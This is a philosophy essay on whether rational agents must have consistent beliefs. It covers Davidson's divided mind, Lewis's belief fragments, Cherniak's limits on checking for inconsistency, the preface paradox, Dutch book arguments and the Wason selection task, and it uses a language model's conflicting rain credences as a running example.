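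In *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, Amen defends partitioning against both objections. He argues that Heil describes weakness of will without explaining the inconsistency in it. The teacher's best judgement is conditional, since it concerns what he should do in light of certain reasons, while his intention is an unconditional judgement in favour of the insult. These produce a contradiction only when combined with his principle that he should act on his best judgement. Amen thinks that an undivided mind holding all three would hold an open contradiction. On the objection about complexity, he says that Heil misplaces the principle, which belongs in a different part of the mind from the intention and isn't one of the intention's causes.

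Amen is right that a strong desire doesn't by itself explain how someone can violate a principle he still holds. But his argument for division assumes that holding contradictory attitudes in one undivided mind amounts to believing a contradiction. An interpreter of the bald man had to resist the same inference. If it is invalid, we can say that the teacher fails to put his attitudes together, and we need not add that they are in different parts of his mind. Davidson came close to accepting this in *Who is Fooled?* (1997), where he says that accepting each of two contradictory propositions separately requires, "or perhaps just" expresses, the idea of thoughts held apart.

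Henden raises a different objection in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind*. He agrees that in weakness of will a desire causes something that it doesn't justify, but he denies that this requires a divided mind. In the garden example, the gardener's wish brings about the visit indirectly, through a flower that the neighbour notices. Similarly, the man's wish to move the branch could bring about his return indirectly, by making him ignore his principle. Henden thinks the number of steps between cause and effect explains why the cause isn't a reason for the effect, so we don't need to divide the mind into parts to explain it.

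This is convincing for weakness of will, but Carlos is a harder case. A long causal chain could explain how he came to believe he will pass, but not how he can keep believing it while also believing he will fail, since the second belief would normally make him give up the first. Something has to keep the two beliefs apart, though it could be just a habit of not thinking about both at once.

### Fragmentation as a general theory of belief

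Carlos's mind is divided because he has a motive for dividing it. Other philosophers think belief is ordinarily divided and that most divisions have nothing to do with painful thoughts. The best-known example comes from David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Lewis had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. He suggested that they belonged to two overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. Both fragments included the belief that the street and the railway were roughly parallel.

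| | Street runs east–west | Railway runs north–south | Street and railway are parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fragment | true | false | true |
| Second fragment | false | true | true |

Lewis could draw conclusions in the usual way within each fragment. From the first he could conclude that the railway ran east–west, and from the second that Nassau Street ran north–south. He therefore believed in one fragment that the street ran east–west and in the other that it didn't. But he didn't believe all three original claims together, because no fragment contained all three.

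Separating these beliefs into fragments also kept Lewis from believing everything. In standard logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction. If the street runs east–west, then either it runs east–west or the moon is made of cheese. If it also doesn't run east–west, the first alternative is false, so the moon is made of cheese. Each step is valid, but the argument combines premises from different fragments, which Lewis held we shouldn't do.

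The restriction also blocks useful inferences. Suppose only the first fragment had contained the fact that a bank closed at four, and only the second had contained the fact that it was already five. Lewis could then have set off for the bank without realising it was closed, even though the two facts are consistent.

When Lewis noticed the conflict about the street, he decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest. He kept the belief that they were parallel, which the fragments had shared, and gave up both beliefs about their directions. Repairing a division can therefore require revising beliefs from both fragments.

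Robert Stalnaker reached a similar view by a different route in *Inquiry* (1984). He represents a belief state as the set of possible situations it leaves open, and a person in that state believes p when p is true in every situation in the set. If her beliefs were inconsistent, no situation would fit them all, so the set would be empty. She would then count as believing every proposition, because the set would contain no situation where it was false. Stalnaker avoids this by letting one person be in several belief states at once, each with its own set. She believes p if p is true throughout at least one set, and she believes "p and q" only if both are true throughout a single set. She can therefore believe p in one state and q in another without believing the conjunction.

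Egan's argument for fragments is mainly about explaining behaviour. In *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, Johnston (2022) writes that Egan finds it hard to see how one action could express two contradictory beliefs, and much easier to see how someone could act on one belief at some times and the other at other times. She adapts Egan's example of Roy, who plays chess very well but explains it badly. During a game, Roy keeps choosing good moves but may be unable to say why they are good.

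Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo (2021) base their theory on when a person can access a piece of information. In an example of theirs that Johnston describes, Jack can answer "Who is Beatrice Ogden?" by saying that she lives in apartment 2H, but he can't answer "Who lives in 2H?" His beliefs aren't inconsistent, but it would be misleading to say simply that he believes, or doesn't believe, that Ogden lives in 2H. Elga and Rayo say that he has the information for the first question but lacks it for the second.

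They apply the same idea to a version of Lewis's example. On foot, Andy thinks that Charing Cross Road runs east–west. On the train, he thinks it runs north–south, because a turn in the route misled him. When he wants to walk to the road, he looks for a north–south street that will cross it, but when someone on the train asks him about it, he answers as if it runs north–south. Because this version specifies when each fragment is active, we can predict how Andy will behave.

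### Fragments that explain too much

Aaron Norby's *Against Fragmentation* (2014) attacks the theory at this point. On the simple view of belief, someone who believes p acts as though p is true. Defenders of fragments have to say instead that the person acts as though p is true when a fragment containing p is active, so predicting what she will do requires knowing which fragment is active. As Johnston reports the argument, psychologists' usual accounts of why only some information is active don't help, because they involve beliefs about different subjects, while different fragments often contain beliefs about the same subject, such as the direction of one road. Norby concludes that defenders can say only that active beliefs affect behaviour and inactive ones don't, which restates what they wanted to explain.

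Johnston agrees that the theory explains too little as it stands, but she doubts that Norby's objection is fatal. The theory's defenders could say more about activation, perhaps by using research on memory, as Christopher Cherniak suggested in the 1980s. Her verdict seems fair. Norby shows that "these beliefs are in different fragments" isn't an explanation by itself, but in Andy's case we also know that one map guides him on foot and the other on the train.

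Without such information, the theory can explain away any inconsistency. If someone gives two conflicting answers, we can always assign them to two fragments, each of which is consistent. This is Egan's worry about theorists who are free to assign a different set of beliefs to every small piece of behaviour. A claim about fragments therefore has to satisfy some conditions before it counts as a discovery about the believer:

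- We can identify what activates a fragment without looking at the answer we want to explain. "On the train" qualifies, and "whenever he says north–south" doesn't.
- The same trigger brings up the same fragment on different occasions.
- Each fragment guides a range of connected answers and choices. A fragment containing only the disputed belief is just a new name for that belief.
- The division predicts behaviour that played no part in drawing it, including which conclusions the believer will fail to reach.

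In the rain example, a language model gives rain a credence of 0.7 in a forecasting task and a dry day a credence of 0.5 in a planning task. The model might have one fragment for forecasts and another for advice. To test this, suppose a user asks whether to hang out her washing, and says it is worth the trouble only if the chance of a dry day is above 0.4. She should keep it indoors if the chance is 0.3, as the forecasting credences imply, but hang it out if the chance is 0.5, as in the planning task. If the model has these two fragments, it should tell her to hang the washing out, and its other advice about the same day should also fit a credence of 0.5. If its advice instead followed 0.3 on some requests and 0.5 on others, with no pattern, dividing the model into these two fragments would not explain its advice.

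Even a successful prediction wouldn't show that fragments correspond to tasks. One fragment may guide many tasks, as Andy's walking map does, and one task may draw on several fragments in turn. If Andy planned a journey that was partly on foot and partly by train, he could contradict himself within one plan. The theory of fragments therefore supports the bounded requirement only where the boundaries between fragments fall between tasks.

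### Using inconsistent beliefs together

Johnston's own objection to fragmentation is that people sometimes need two inconsistent beliefs in the same piece of reasoning. Her example is Joseph, who has resolved to stop smoking after failing several times. His record supports the belief that he will smoke again. But whether he smokes is up to him, and he can hardly plan to stop without believing that he will stop. He is now considering an expensive bet with a friend that he won't smoke for a month. He would ignore his control over his actions if he used only the first belief, and good evidence if he used only the second. Johnston thinks he should hold both beliefs and weigh the considerations behind each.

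Johnston doesn't think this is acceptable everywhere. Someone who finds two conflicting figures in her tax records has made a mistake and must correct it before going on. Joseph's beliefs are different because they come from different "modes of reasoning". A mode is a set of rules and habits that developed to handle a common kind of problem, such as predicting behaviour from past cases or deciding what to do. Johnston expects consistency within a mode but not always between modes, and she admits that she has no general rule for what people may infer when they use several.

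If Johnston is right, even the bounded requirement is too strong, since deciding whether to accept the bet is a single task. But Joseph may not need two contradictory beliefs. Suppose the bet would win him £100 or lose him £300. If only the money matters, he should accept it when

100 × p > 300 × (1 − p),

where p is his credence that he will last the month. This holds when p is above 0.75. If his credence is 0.6, he should refuse. That one number can take into account both his past failures and the strength of his resolution. Johnston sets credences aside, partly because she doubts that they would help him decide what to do, but for a bet they clearly do. Her example is better evidence that people consult conflicting ways of thinking within one task than that they must end up with contradictory beliefs.

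### Attributing inconsistent beliefs

Behind this disagreement is the question whether an interpreter could ever attribute beliefs that someone knows to be inconsistent. Davidson says no, because a person who surveyed both beliefs together would lose one of them. Johnston reconstructs his argument as follows:

1. We can interpret someone as having a set of beliefs only if the relations between them aren't too irrational.
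2. A set of beliefs that the person knows to be inconsistent is too irrational.
3. So we can't interpret anyone as having such a set.
4. A person has a set of beliefs only if we can interpret her as having it.
5. So nobody has beliefs that she knows to be inconsistent.

She accepts the first and fourth claims for the sake of argument and rejects the second. Interpretation requires a person's beliefs to be mostly consistent, and one known inconsistency doesn't prevent that. She also argues that knowing a set of beliefs contains a false one is different from thinking a particular belief is false. We shouldn't attribute a belief to someone who thinks it is false, but a person may know that a set contains a false belief without knowing which one it is.

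This distinction works better for large sets of beliefs than for pairs. Someone who notices that her three beliefs about the date of a meeting conflict knows that at least one is false, but she may not know which, and each may still seem well supported. By contrast, someone who believes "I will smoke" already takes "I won't smoke" to be false. By Johnston's rule, an interpreter who attributes the first belief therefore has a strong reason not to attribute the second.

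Johnston has another argument that doesn't rely on this distinction. When we attribute beliefs to someone, we may want to show how she would justify her view or describe how she came to hold it. Johnston imagines a voter who at first supports a higher tax on cigarettes because smokers cost the public more. After reading that parking fines fall unfairly on poorer people, the voter looks into smokers' incomes and comes to oppose the tax. She might tell a stranger only that the tax is unfair to people with less money, but tell a friend the whole story, including her half-formed opinions and changes of direction. Consistency matters most for the short justification. If an interpreter removed every conflict from the longer story, the voter might seem to have ignored evidence that in fact troubled her, which could be a worse charge than inconsistency.

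Johnston is right that charity doesn't always favour the most consistent interpretation. But much of the conflict in a story like the voter's is between her earlier and current beliefs, and she can change her mind without being inconsistent at any one time. To attribute an inconsistency to her at one time, an interpreter would have to show that both beliefs were still affecting what she thought or did. Johnston's argument allows for this in principle, especially for larger sets of beliefs, but a mostly consistent background is still necessary.

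### The possibility of irrational modules

Carlos and Lewis each have parts that are reasonable when taken separately, but a mind might also have a part that is largely unreasonable in itself. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, uses this possibility to argue against everyone who makes rationality a condition of having beliefs and desires. By "module" he means roughly any component of the mind that has its own function and can be isolated from the rest. His example is based on the id, the part of the mind in which Freud located our most primitive wishes. On Freud's account, a hungry infant's wish to be fed may lead it to imagine a meal and, whatever the evidence, treat the meal as real for a time.

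Gibson argues that scientists could in principle discover a module that has beliefs and desires but is largely irrational. His opponents say that anything with beliefs and desires must, as a matter of logic, be largely rational. Since no one could discover something logically impossible, Gibson concludes that the requirement can't be a matter of logic. His argument needs only the possibility of such a discovery, so it doesn't depend on Freud's theory being true.

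A follower of Davidson would reply that the module has no beliefs or wishes. If its states don't respond to evidence or fit together as reasons, they are arational, like the causes of a headache. Gibson anticipates replies that exempt modules from rational norms, including the suggestion that the norms apply to a whole person and not to her parts. The disagreement is about what gives a state its content. If causal links to the world can make something a wish for food, a module could have such wishes while reasoning very badly. But if content depends mainly on rational relations, describing the module as having wishes assumes what Gibson is trying to prove. The mere possibility of such a module can't settle this, but a psychological theory that predicted behaviour better by attributing beliefs and wishes to a module would support Gibson's view.

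Irrational modules are hardest to reconcile with the view that every part of a mind must be consistent. Davidson said that a part must be more consistent than the whole person, and an irrational module would violate that condition. A person could still meet his more general requirement, that a believer be largely consistent overall, if the module were a small part of an otherwise reasonable mind. But if having beliefs depended only on consistency within each part, consistency elsewhere in the mind couldn't make up for the module's inconsistency.

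## How much consistency a limited reasoner owes

Rationality might require perfect consistency, although having beliefs doesn't, as even Davidson allowed. The main reason to doubt that rationality requires it is that nobody can find all the inconsistencies in their own beliefs.

### Why nobody can check everything

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, calls our limited cognitive capacities and time the finitary predicament. He adds that a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy and all the time until the heat death of the universe would share it.

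*Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (Cherniak, 1988) includes a calculation that shows how quickly the limits apply. A truth table can test whether a set of beliefs is consistent. It has one line for each way of making the basic propositions true or false, and the beliefs are consistent if all of them are true on at least one line. Two independent propositions need 4 lines, three need 8, and n need 2ⁿ. Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton and runs for 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe.

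Light travels about 3.0 × 10¹⁰ centimetres a second, and Cherniak takes a proton to be 10⁻¹³ centimetres across. The computer therefore checks about 3.0 × 10²³ lines a second. Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the total is

6.3 × 10¹⁷ × 3.0 × 10²³ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁴¹ lines.

The computer could finish the table for 137 propositions, which has 2¹³⁷ (about 1.7 × 10⁴¹) lines, but not the table for 138, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak uses a slightly lower rate, 2.9 × 10²³ lines a second, which gives the same limit. (His article prints the time per line as 2.9 × 10⁻²³ seconds, which seems to be a slip, but his total doesn't depend on it.) The exact inputs hardly matter, because each further proposition doubles the table. If the universe is 13.8 billion years old, as currently estimated, the limit falls to 136. A computer a billion times faster would raise it by only about 30.

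The calculation rules out only truth tables, which are a crude method. Modern programs settle many consistency problems that involve thousands of basic propositions, because they can skip most of a truth table's lines. But nobody has found a method that is fast for every set of propositions, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. For beliefs that also involve "all" and "some", Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no method can give the right answer in every case. So Cherniak is right that a finite agent can't guarantee the consistency of everything it believes.

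Even a much less ambitious check, comparing items only in pairs, would take too long. Cherniak estimates that an adult's mind contains about 2.3 million words, concepts, facts, memories and goals. These form about 2.6 trillion pairs, and comparing them at one pair a second would take about 84,000 years. The check would also miss any conflict that takes three beliefs to produce.

### Some inferences, but not all

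Cherniak therefore proposes weaker conditions for having beliefs. A believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that would help satisfy her desires if her beliefs were true. She must also eliminate some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies among her beliefs.

Suppose a woman standing below a dam believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. If she could never conclude that the dam will break, even to save her life, we would have no reason to attribute these beliefs to her. Someone who spent her time deducing "p and p" from p, and then "p and p and p", would also fail as a reasoner, because her inferences would be valid but useless. But many people accept the axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether they imply Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and we don't deny that these people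 accept the axioms.

Cherniak's "some but not all" is a condition for having beliefs. His standard for what an agent ought to do is stricter: she should make all the sound inferences that are both feasible for her and apparently useful. If she overlooks an obvious and important consequence of her beliefs, she still has those beliefs but has reasoned badly. She can ignore the countless useless consequences, since deducing them would waste time she needs for other things. For the same reason, even trying to remove every inconsistency would be irrational.

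Cherniak thought Davidson had confused the two standards by treating perfectly consistent preferences as a condition for having preferences at all. That is a fair reading of some of Davidson's earlier remarks, but not of his later example of the three houses, where he treats circular preferences as a mistake made by someone who does have preferences.

Daniel Dennett asked what could justify setting the standard of rationality anywhere below perfection. Cherniak answers that the right standard depends on the agent's psychology, including which inferences it finds easy. Simon Evnine objects in *The Universality of Logic* that there are some inferences every rational creature must be able to make. Cherniak left open whether there are such inferences. Evnine is probably right about the simplest ones, such as the inference from "p and q" to p. Daniel Hoek's more recent account of minimal rationality,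 in *Unstructured Content*, likewise requires believers to see the direct consequences of their beliefs and avoid blatant inconsistencies. But an agent can have all these abilities and still give conflicting answers in two tasks, because it may never consider the answers together.

One could also treat perfect consistency as an ideal to approach, as physicists treat a frictionless surface. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, replies to Cherniak by distinguishing idealisations that only simplify quantities, and that we can reverse, from those we can't. Perfect consistency probably isn't the reversible kind. Making Cherniak's computer a thousand times faster would let it handle only ten more propositions, so gradually adding resources would bring it hardly any closer to checking millions of beliefs.

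### Why a good memory leaves gaps

Limited search also affects how a mind should store its beliefs. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, uses the standard psychological model, in which people can keep only about six items in mind at once. Only these items can serve as premises, and he expects more consistency of them than of stored beliefs. Someone working through a long proof may show that a = b and, much later, that b = c, yet miss that a = c because she isn't thinking of both results. If she had both in mind and still couldn't see it, we would wonder whether she had understood them.

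Everything else has to come from storage. We can't search all of it, so we do better if we store beliefs by subject and search only the part that seems relevant. Cherniak's example of how this can go wrong is a man who lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. He knows that flames ignite petrol, but he is thinking of the match as a source of light, so that knowledge doesn't come to mind. A mind that stored beliefs in no order would make far more mistakes. Cherniak concludes that "global rationality requires some local irrationality."

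He also describes how the storage can go wrong. An agent with too many small compartments rarely considers related beliefs together, while one with a few large, sharply separated compartments starts to resemble several people. Even a moderate number of compartments won't help if they separate beliefs that the agent needs to combine.

This is a better argument for tolerating inconsistency across tasks than the fact that minds are divided, because it gives a reason for the divisions. But it justifies a way of organising beliefs, not every mistake that results. The man with the match should still have thought of the petrol. In the rain example, the credences of 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for a dry day concern the same subject, and checking them against each other takes one addition. If anything depends on both, Cherniak's standard requires the model to make that check, because it is feasible and apparently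 useful. By contrast, if someone picks up inconsistent beliefs about welding from a lecture and never thinks about welding again, as Johnston imagines, sorting them out would be a waste of effort.

### The preface paradox

Some people knowingly accept an inconsistency in their beliefs and seem right to do so. In 1965 David Makinson described such a case, now known as the preface paradox. An author believes every claim in her book because she has checked each one carefully. In the preface, she admits that the book surely contains mistakes. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

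Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims and her credence in each is 0.99. Her credence that all of them are true should be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so she should have a credence of about 0.63 that at least one is false. If we say that she believes whatever she gives a credence of at least 0.99, she doesn't yet believe that the book contains a mistake. With 459 such claims she would. She would then have 460 beliefs that can't all be true, and all of them would meet the same high standard.

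Neta, in *Coherence*, considers such an author incoherent and therefore not fully rational, because any support for what she writes in the preface can be a reason to reject what she writes in the rest of the book. How strong this reason is depends heavily on the book's length. The last column below gives the credence she should have in a particular claim after learning for certain that at least one claim in the book is false.

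| Independent claims, each at 0.99 | Probability that all are true | Credence in one claim if at least one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.497 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.984 |
| 459 | 0.010 | 0.990 |

If a book made only two claims, learning that it contained a mistake would lower her credence in each from 0.99 to about 0.5. If it made 100, her credence in each would fall only to 0.984, which gives her little reason to reject any of them. This supports Cherniak's argument that the size of the set explains our reactions. It is absurd to assert p and q and add that one of them is false. But a person's whole body of beliefs almost certainly contains inconsistencies already, so adding the belief that some of them are false does little harm, and that belief is very likely to be true.

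The figure of 0.37 assumes that the claims are independent. If they were either all true or all false, the probability that all were true would be 0.99. Neta gives an example at the other extreme, a lottery with exactly one winning ticket. With 100 tickets, the credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.99, but the probability that they all lose is 0. He points out that a person can't coherently believe of each ticket that it will lose while also believing that one will win, but can coherently have a credence of 0.99 that each ticket will lose and a credence of 1 that one will win.

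### Whether consistency is a norm in its own right

David Christensen argued from such cases in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) that rationality doesn't require all of a person's beliefs to be consistent. He held that logic instead constrains her credences, which must be probabilistically coherent. The preface writer meets this standard, since the rules of probability allow a credence of 0.99 in each claim and 0.37 in all of them together. Because the rain model's credences are incoherent, the standard can permit the writer's inconsistent beliefs without excusing the model.

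Cherniak's difficulty also applies to credences, however. A perfectly coherent agent gives every logical truth a credence of 1, so it would have to recognise all of them, which no finite agent can do. Christensen's norm is best understood as an ideal for judging a set of credences, since we can't blame an agent for every departure from it.

Niko Kolodny questions whether we have any reason to be consistent as such. In *How Does Coherence Matter?* (2007), he points out that the same evidence can't adequately support both p and not-p, so anyone who believes both has at least one belief she shouldn't have. The unsupported belief is the mistake, and the inconsistency is just a sign of it. On this view, we may not need a norm that applies across tasks to explain what went wrong in the rain example. If the weather data support a credence of 0.7 in rain, the model misjudged them when it planned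 the party.

But suppose the data are vague enough to make any credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.7 reasonable. Then the model respected its evidence both times, and we can't fault it on the evidence alone. If we still think the model shouldn't use 0.7 for one purpose and 0.5 for another on the same day, we need a separate norm of coherence.

Alex Worsnip defends such a norm in *The Conflict of Evidence and Coherence* (2018) by arguing that evidence can mislead a person about what her evidence supports. For example, a nurse might correctly work out a dose from a patient's chart, and then a usually reliable colleague might mistakenly tell her that the chart doesn't support it. If she follows her evidence on both questions, she will believe both that the dose is right and that her evidence doesn't support this, which is incoherent. A critic could reply that the colleague's remark also weakens her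 evidence for the dose, so she should give up her belief about it. If so, the example doesn't show that coherence and evidence can conflict.

Worsnip's later book *Fitting Things Together* (2021) defines a combination of attitudes as incoherent when it is in the nature of those attitudes that anyone who has them all will be disposed to give one up once she sees clearly that she has them. A writer can consider the preface and claims of her long book together and feel no pressure to change anything, so her beliefs needn't be incoherent in this sense. Someone who sees that she has credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain would normally feel such pressure. If this account is correct, whether two attitudes are incoherent doesn't depend on whether they came from the same task, though an agent that never considers them together will have no occasion to revise them.

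### A certain loss

There is also a more practical argument for coherence. An agent whose credence in rain is 0.7 should consider 0.70 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Suppose the rain model buys that ticket at 0.70, based on its forecast. It also pays 0.50, based on its plan, for a ticket that pays 1 if the day stays dry.

| Tomorrow | Rain ticket | Dry ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
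| Rain | 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Dry | −0.70 | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 | −0.20 |

The model has spent 1.20 on two tickets that together are certain to pay 1. If its two credences had added up to 0.8, an opponent could have bought both tickets from it for 0.80 and collected 1. Only credences that add up to exactly 1 avoid both losses. (Arbitrage scores for forecasting models use the same arithmetic.)

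On Neta's account, such a loss might matter to rationality because only good luck can save a thinker from ruin when she violates a requirement of rationality. But the argument is harder to apply across two tasks than within one, because applying it across tasks requires several further assumptions.

One assumption is that the same agent made both bets. In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), Christensen considered a married couple who disagree about probabilities. A bookmaker could bet with each of them so that the couple loses whatever happens, yet neither need be irrational, because two people are allowed to disagree. If two separate systems had made the forecast and the plan, whoever owned both would lose the 0.20, but the loss wouldn't show that either system was incoherent.

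The argument also assumes that both results go to one account, since otherwise the totals in the table make no sense. If the forecast is scored for accuracy and the plan earns the guests' gratitude, there may be no common measure for adding them up.

Finally, something has to bring the two bets together. An opponent could do this, but so could ordinary circumstances. Suppose a café owner follows the forecast and pays £70 for insurance that pays £100 if it rains. She also follows the plan and spends £50 on ice cream, which she can sell for £100 if the day is dry but must throw away if it isn't. She loses £20 whether or not it rains, though neither the insurer nor the supplier was trying to exploit her.

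Frederic Schick raised a different objection in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986). The Dutch book argument depends on adding up the values of bets that the agent considered one at a time, but things can be worth more or less together than separately, as a left shoe and a right shoe are worth more as a pair. An agent that already holds the rain ticket may refuse to pay 0.50 for the dry ticket because it can see that the two would cost 1.20 and pay 1. It would then avoid the loss without changing either credence.

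Schick is right that incoherent credences don't force anyone to accept a losing combination of bets. But his objection is less helpful to someone who defends a purely bounded standard, because to refuse the second ticket, the agent has to remember the first and consider both together. The bounded standard doesn't require that kind of comparison across tasks. An agent that considers each task on its own will price each ticket separately and so accept the combination.

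Christensen's version of the argument doesn't depend on whether the agent bets. He holds that credences commit an agent to regarding certain prices as fair. The rain model's credences make 0.70 and 0.50 fair prices for two tickets that together are worth exactly 1. There is something wrong with these valuations even if nobody offers the model the tickets. The argument still assumes that both credences belong to one agent.

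### Small worlds

Any choice may affect any other, so decision theory might seem to require an agent to consider its whole life at once. Leonard Savage discussed this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he derived credences and values from axioms about preference, by contrasting two proverbs. Following "look before you leap" would mean considering everything that might happen and then choosing one policy for an entire life. Savage thought this was far beyond anyone's power, even for planning a picnic. In practice we follow "cross that bridge when you come to it" and apply the theory to a small world, a simplified problem that leaves out most distinctions between possible situations.

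A small world is close to what we have been calling a task. An agent that satisfies Savage's axioms within a small world has coherent credences there. But the axioms don't guarantee that those credences agree with its credences in another small world, or with the ones it would have if it considered a larger world containing both.

All of a person's choices within a simplified problem can satisfy the axioms and still give us the wrong credence. Suppose a host has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in a dry day. We try to measure her credences by offering her bets with a crate of cold lemonade as the prize, and we assume the crate is equally valuable to her in any weather. In fact it is worth 7 to her on a dry day and 3 on a wet one. A bet on a dry day is then worth 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 to her, and a bet on rain is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. She is indifferent between the two, so her credence in a dry day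 would appear to be 0.5 rather than 0.3.

Savage recognised this possibility and thought it unlikely to mislead people often, but he had no practical test for ruling it out and no general rules for choosing small worlds. The same possibility is a reason to be careful when inferring an agent's credences from its plans. The rain model stated its credence of 0.5 outright. If we had instead inferred it from advice about the party, the conflict with the forecast might have come from the way we measured it.

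Savage's small worlds only partly support the bounded requirement. They show that even the standard theory of rational choice has to proceed one limited problem at a time. But Savage thought a small world was a bad simplification if its credences differed from those of the larger world, even if they were coherent within the small world.

### When a bounded standard is enough

Consistency within each task is enough when a conflict across tasks makes no difference to what happens. If an outdoor party is worth the risk whenever the chance of a dry day is above 0.2, credences of 0.3 and 0.5 lead to the same decision. The conflict also does little harm when the answers go to different people who never combine them, though on Christensen's view the valuations would still be faulty.

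When a conflict could make a difference, the cost of checking has to be weighed against the expected loss. Roughly, a check is worthwhile when

chance that both answers affect the same account × stake × expected gap > cost of checking.

If that chance is 5%, the stake is £100 and the expected gap is 0.2, the expected loss is £1, so a comparison is worth a few pence but not an afternoon's work. The agent can't do this calculation for every pair of its beliefs without running into Cherniak's problem again, so it needs a rule of thumb, such as comparing its estimates of the same quantity before it stakes money on both.

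A bounded standard is most dangerous when someone else can choose which task the agent does next. The rain model's plan implies a credence of 0.5 in rain, so an opponent could buy the rain ticket from it for 0.50 by presenting the sale as part of planning the party. He could then sell the ticket back for 0.70 by presenting the purchase as part of forecasting. He would make 0.20 whatever the weather, and could repeat the trade as long as the model kept treating the tasks separately.

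Conflicting beliefs can also cause problems without any betting. O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, imagines a city whose inhabitants believe whatever anyone tells them. They may believe both that it is Christmas and that it isn't. They can act sensibly enough on whichever belief they have in mind, but when first one and then the other comes to mind, they stand around unable to decide whether to put up the decorations.

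## When two conflicting answers are a real inconsistency

An agent can give two answers that can't both be true without having conflicting beliefs. Two such answers show conflicting beliefs only under four conditions:

- The answers are about the same proposition.
- The agent held both views at the same time.
- Each answer expresses what the agent thinks.
- The agent took both questions to be asking for the same thing.

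An ambiguous word can make two answers look contradictory when they are about different propositions. Johnston gives as a possible case of inconsistent beliefs that we think of ordinary objects as solid and also as mostly empty space. But someone who calls a table solid at dinner may mean only that it will hold the plates, and the same person may deny that it is solid in a physics class, meaning that its atoms are mostly empty.

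People also change their minds. In another of Johnston's examples, someone says that lichen is a moss and later says that it isn't, presumably because she has learned something in between. This explanation is less plausible if she keeps switching back and forth without learning anything new.

An answer may not express what the agent thinks. Johnston imagines falsely telling a friend who has an irrational fear of fungus that lichen is a moss, so that the friend will come on a hike. An actor doesn't believe his lines either, and a chatbot playing a character at a user's request may not believe what it says. A slip of the tongue can also fail to express what the speaker thinks, as when a passenger giving directions says "left" while pointing right. Some slips are harder to classify. The philosopher Tamar Gendler once borrowed cash from a friend because she had forgotten her wallet, then looked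 for the wallet to put the cash in. Johnston thinks Gendler really did have inconsistent beliefs for a moment, though one could also say that her hand was following a habit.

An agent may give conflicting answers because it understood the question differently each time. A pupil asked for the next number after 2, 4, 8 might say 16 one day, because she assumes that each number is double the last, and 14 another day, because she assumes that the steps grow by two each time. Each answer is right for the question as she understood it.

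### Wason's four-card task

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people's wrong answers in reasoning experiments show bad reasoning or one of these misunderstandings. Much of the argument concerns the selection task, the experiment with letter and number cards that Ludwig discusses. Peter Wason invented it in the 1960s. In his original version, the cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and subjects have to find out whether it is true that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

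The expected answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would make the rule false. *Semantics as a Foundation for Psychology* (Stenning and van Lambalgen, 2001) reports typical results in which only 4% of subjects chose A and 7, while 46% chose A and 4.

People do much better with some familiar rules. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich 1985) describes an experiment in which 22 of 24 subjects chose correctly when the cards were envelopes and the rule was that a sealed one had a fivepenny stamp. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked subjects to imagine that they were police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar, and 75% knew which people to check, according to the magazine Nautilus. But subjects must actually be familiar with the rule. *Psychology Classics* (2012) notes that Griggs and Cox could not reproduce the improvement in American subjects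 with the earlier postage rule or a similar rule about travel.

According to a University of Sussex class handout, solving a familiar version generally doesn't help people with the abstract one, and most don't notice that the problems have the same form. This looks like a cross-task inconsistency, since the same person treats two instances of "if p then q" differently, but Stenning and van Lambalgen deny that the forms are the same. A nineteen-year-old with a beer breaks the law on drinking but doesn't show that the law is false. Subjects in the bar version have to find out who is disobeying a rule, while those with the letter cards have to find out whether a rule is true. Stenning and van Lambalgen acknowledge that Amit Almor and Steven Sloman got good results in 1996 with rules about everyday physics, which nobody can disobey, so this difference can't account for all of the improvement.

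### Bad reasoning or a lapse

Stich thinks experiments like Wason's can show that people reason badly. His best evidence comes from what subjects did after answering. In one version, half of each card was hidden, and the rule was that every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. Only 5 of 128 students correctly chose which cards to uncover to test the rule. Some said they needed to uncover only the card with a circle on the left. The experimenters then also uncovered the card with no circle on the right, revealing a circle on the left. Many subjects agreed that this card made the rule false but still insisted that they had needed to see only the other one. They were talking about the same cards in the same conversation, and they had just seen why the second card mattered.

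L. J. Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could show that people are irrational. He says we find the rules of good reasoning by collecting people's intuitions about which particular inferences are good and building the simplest theory that fits most of them. A psychologist who wants to describe people's competence, their underlying ability to reason, must use the same intuitions in the same way. The two theories will therefore match, so people's competence can't be at fault. Any mistakes must be errors of performance, caused by things like inattention or limited memory.

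Cohen compared reasoning to grammar. A person can know English and still sometimes garble a sentence. Some errors of performance are even predictable. Most English speakers get lost in "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died", although it follows the rules of English. So Cohen could be right even though so many people choose A and 4.

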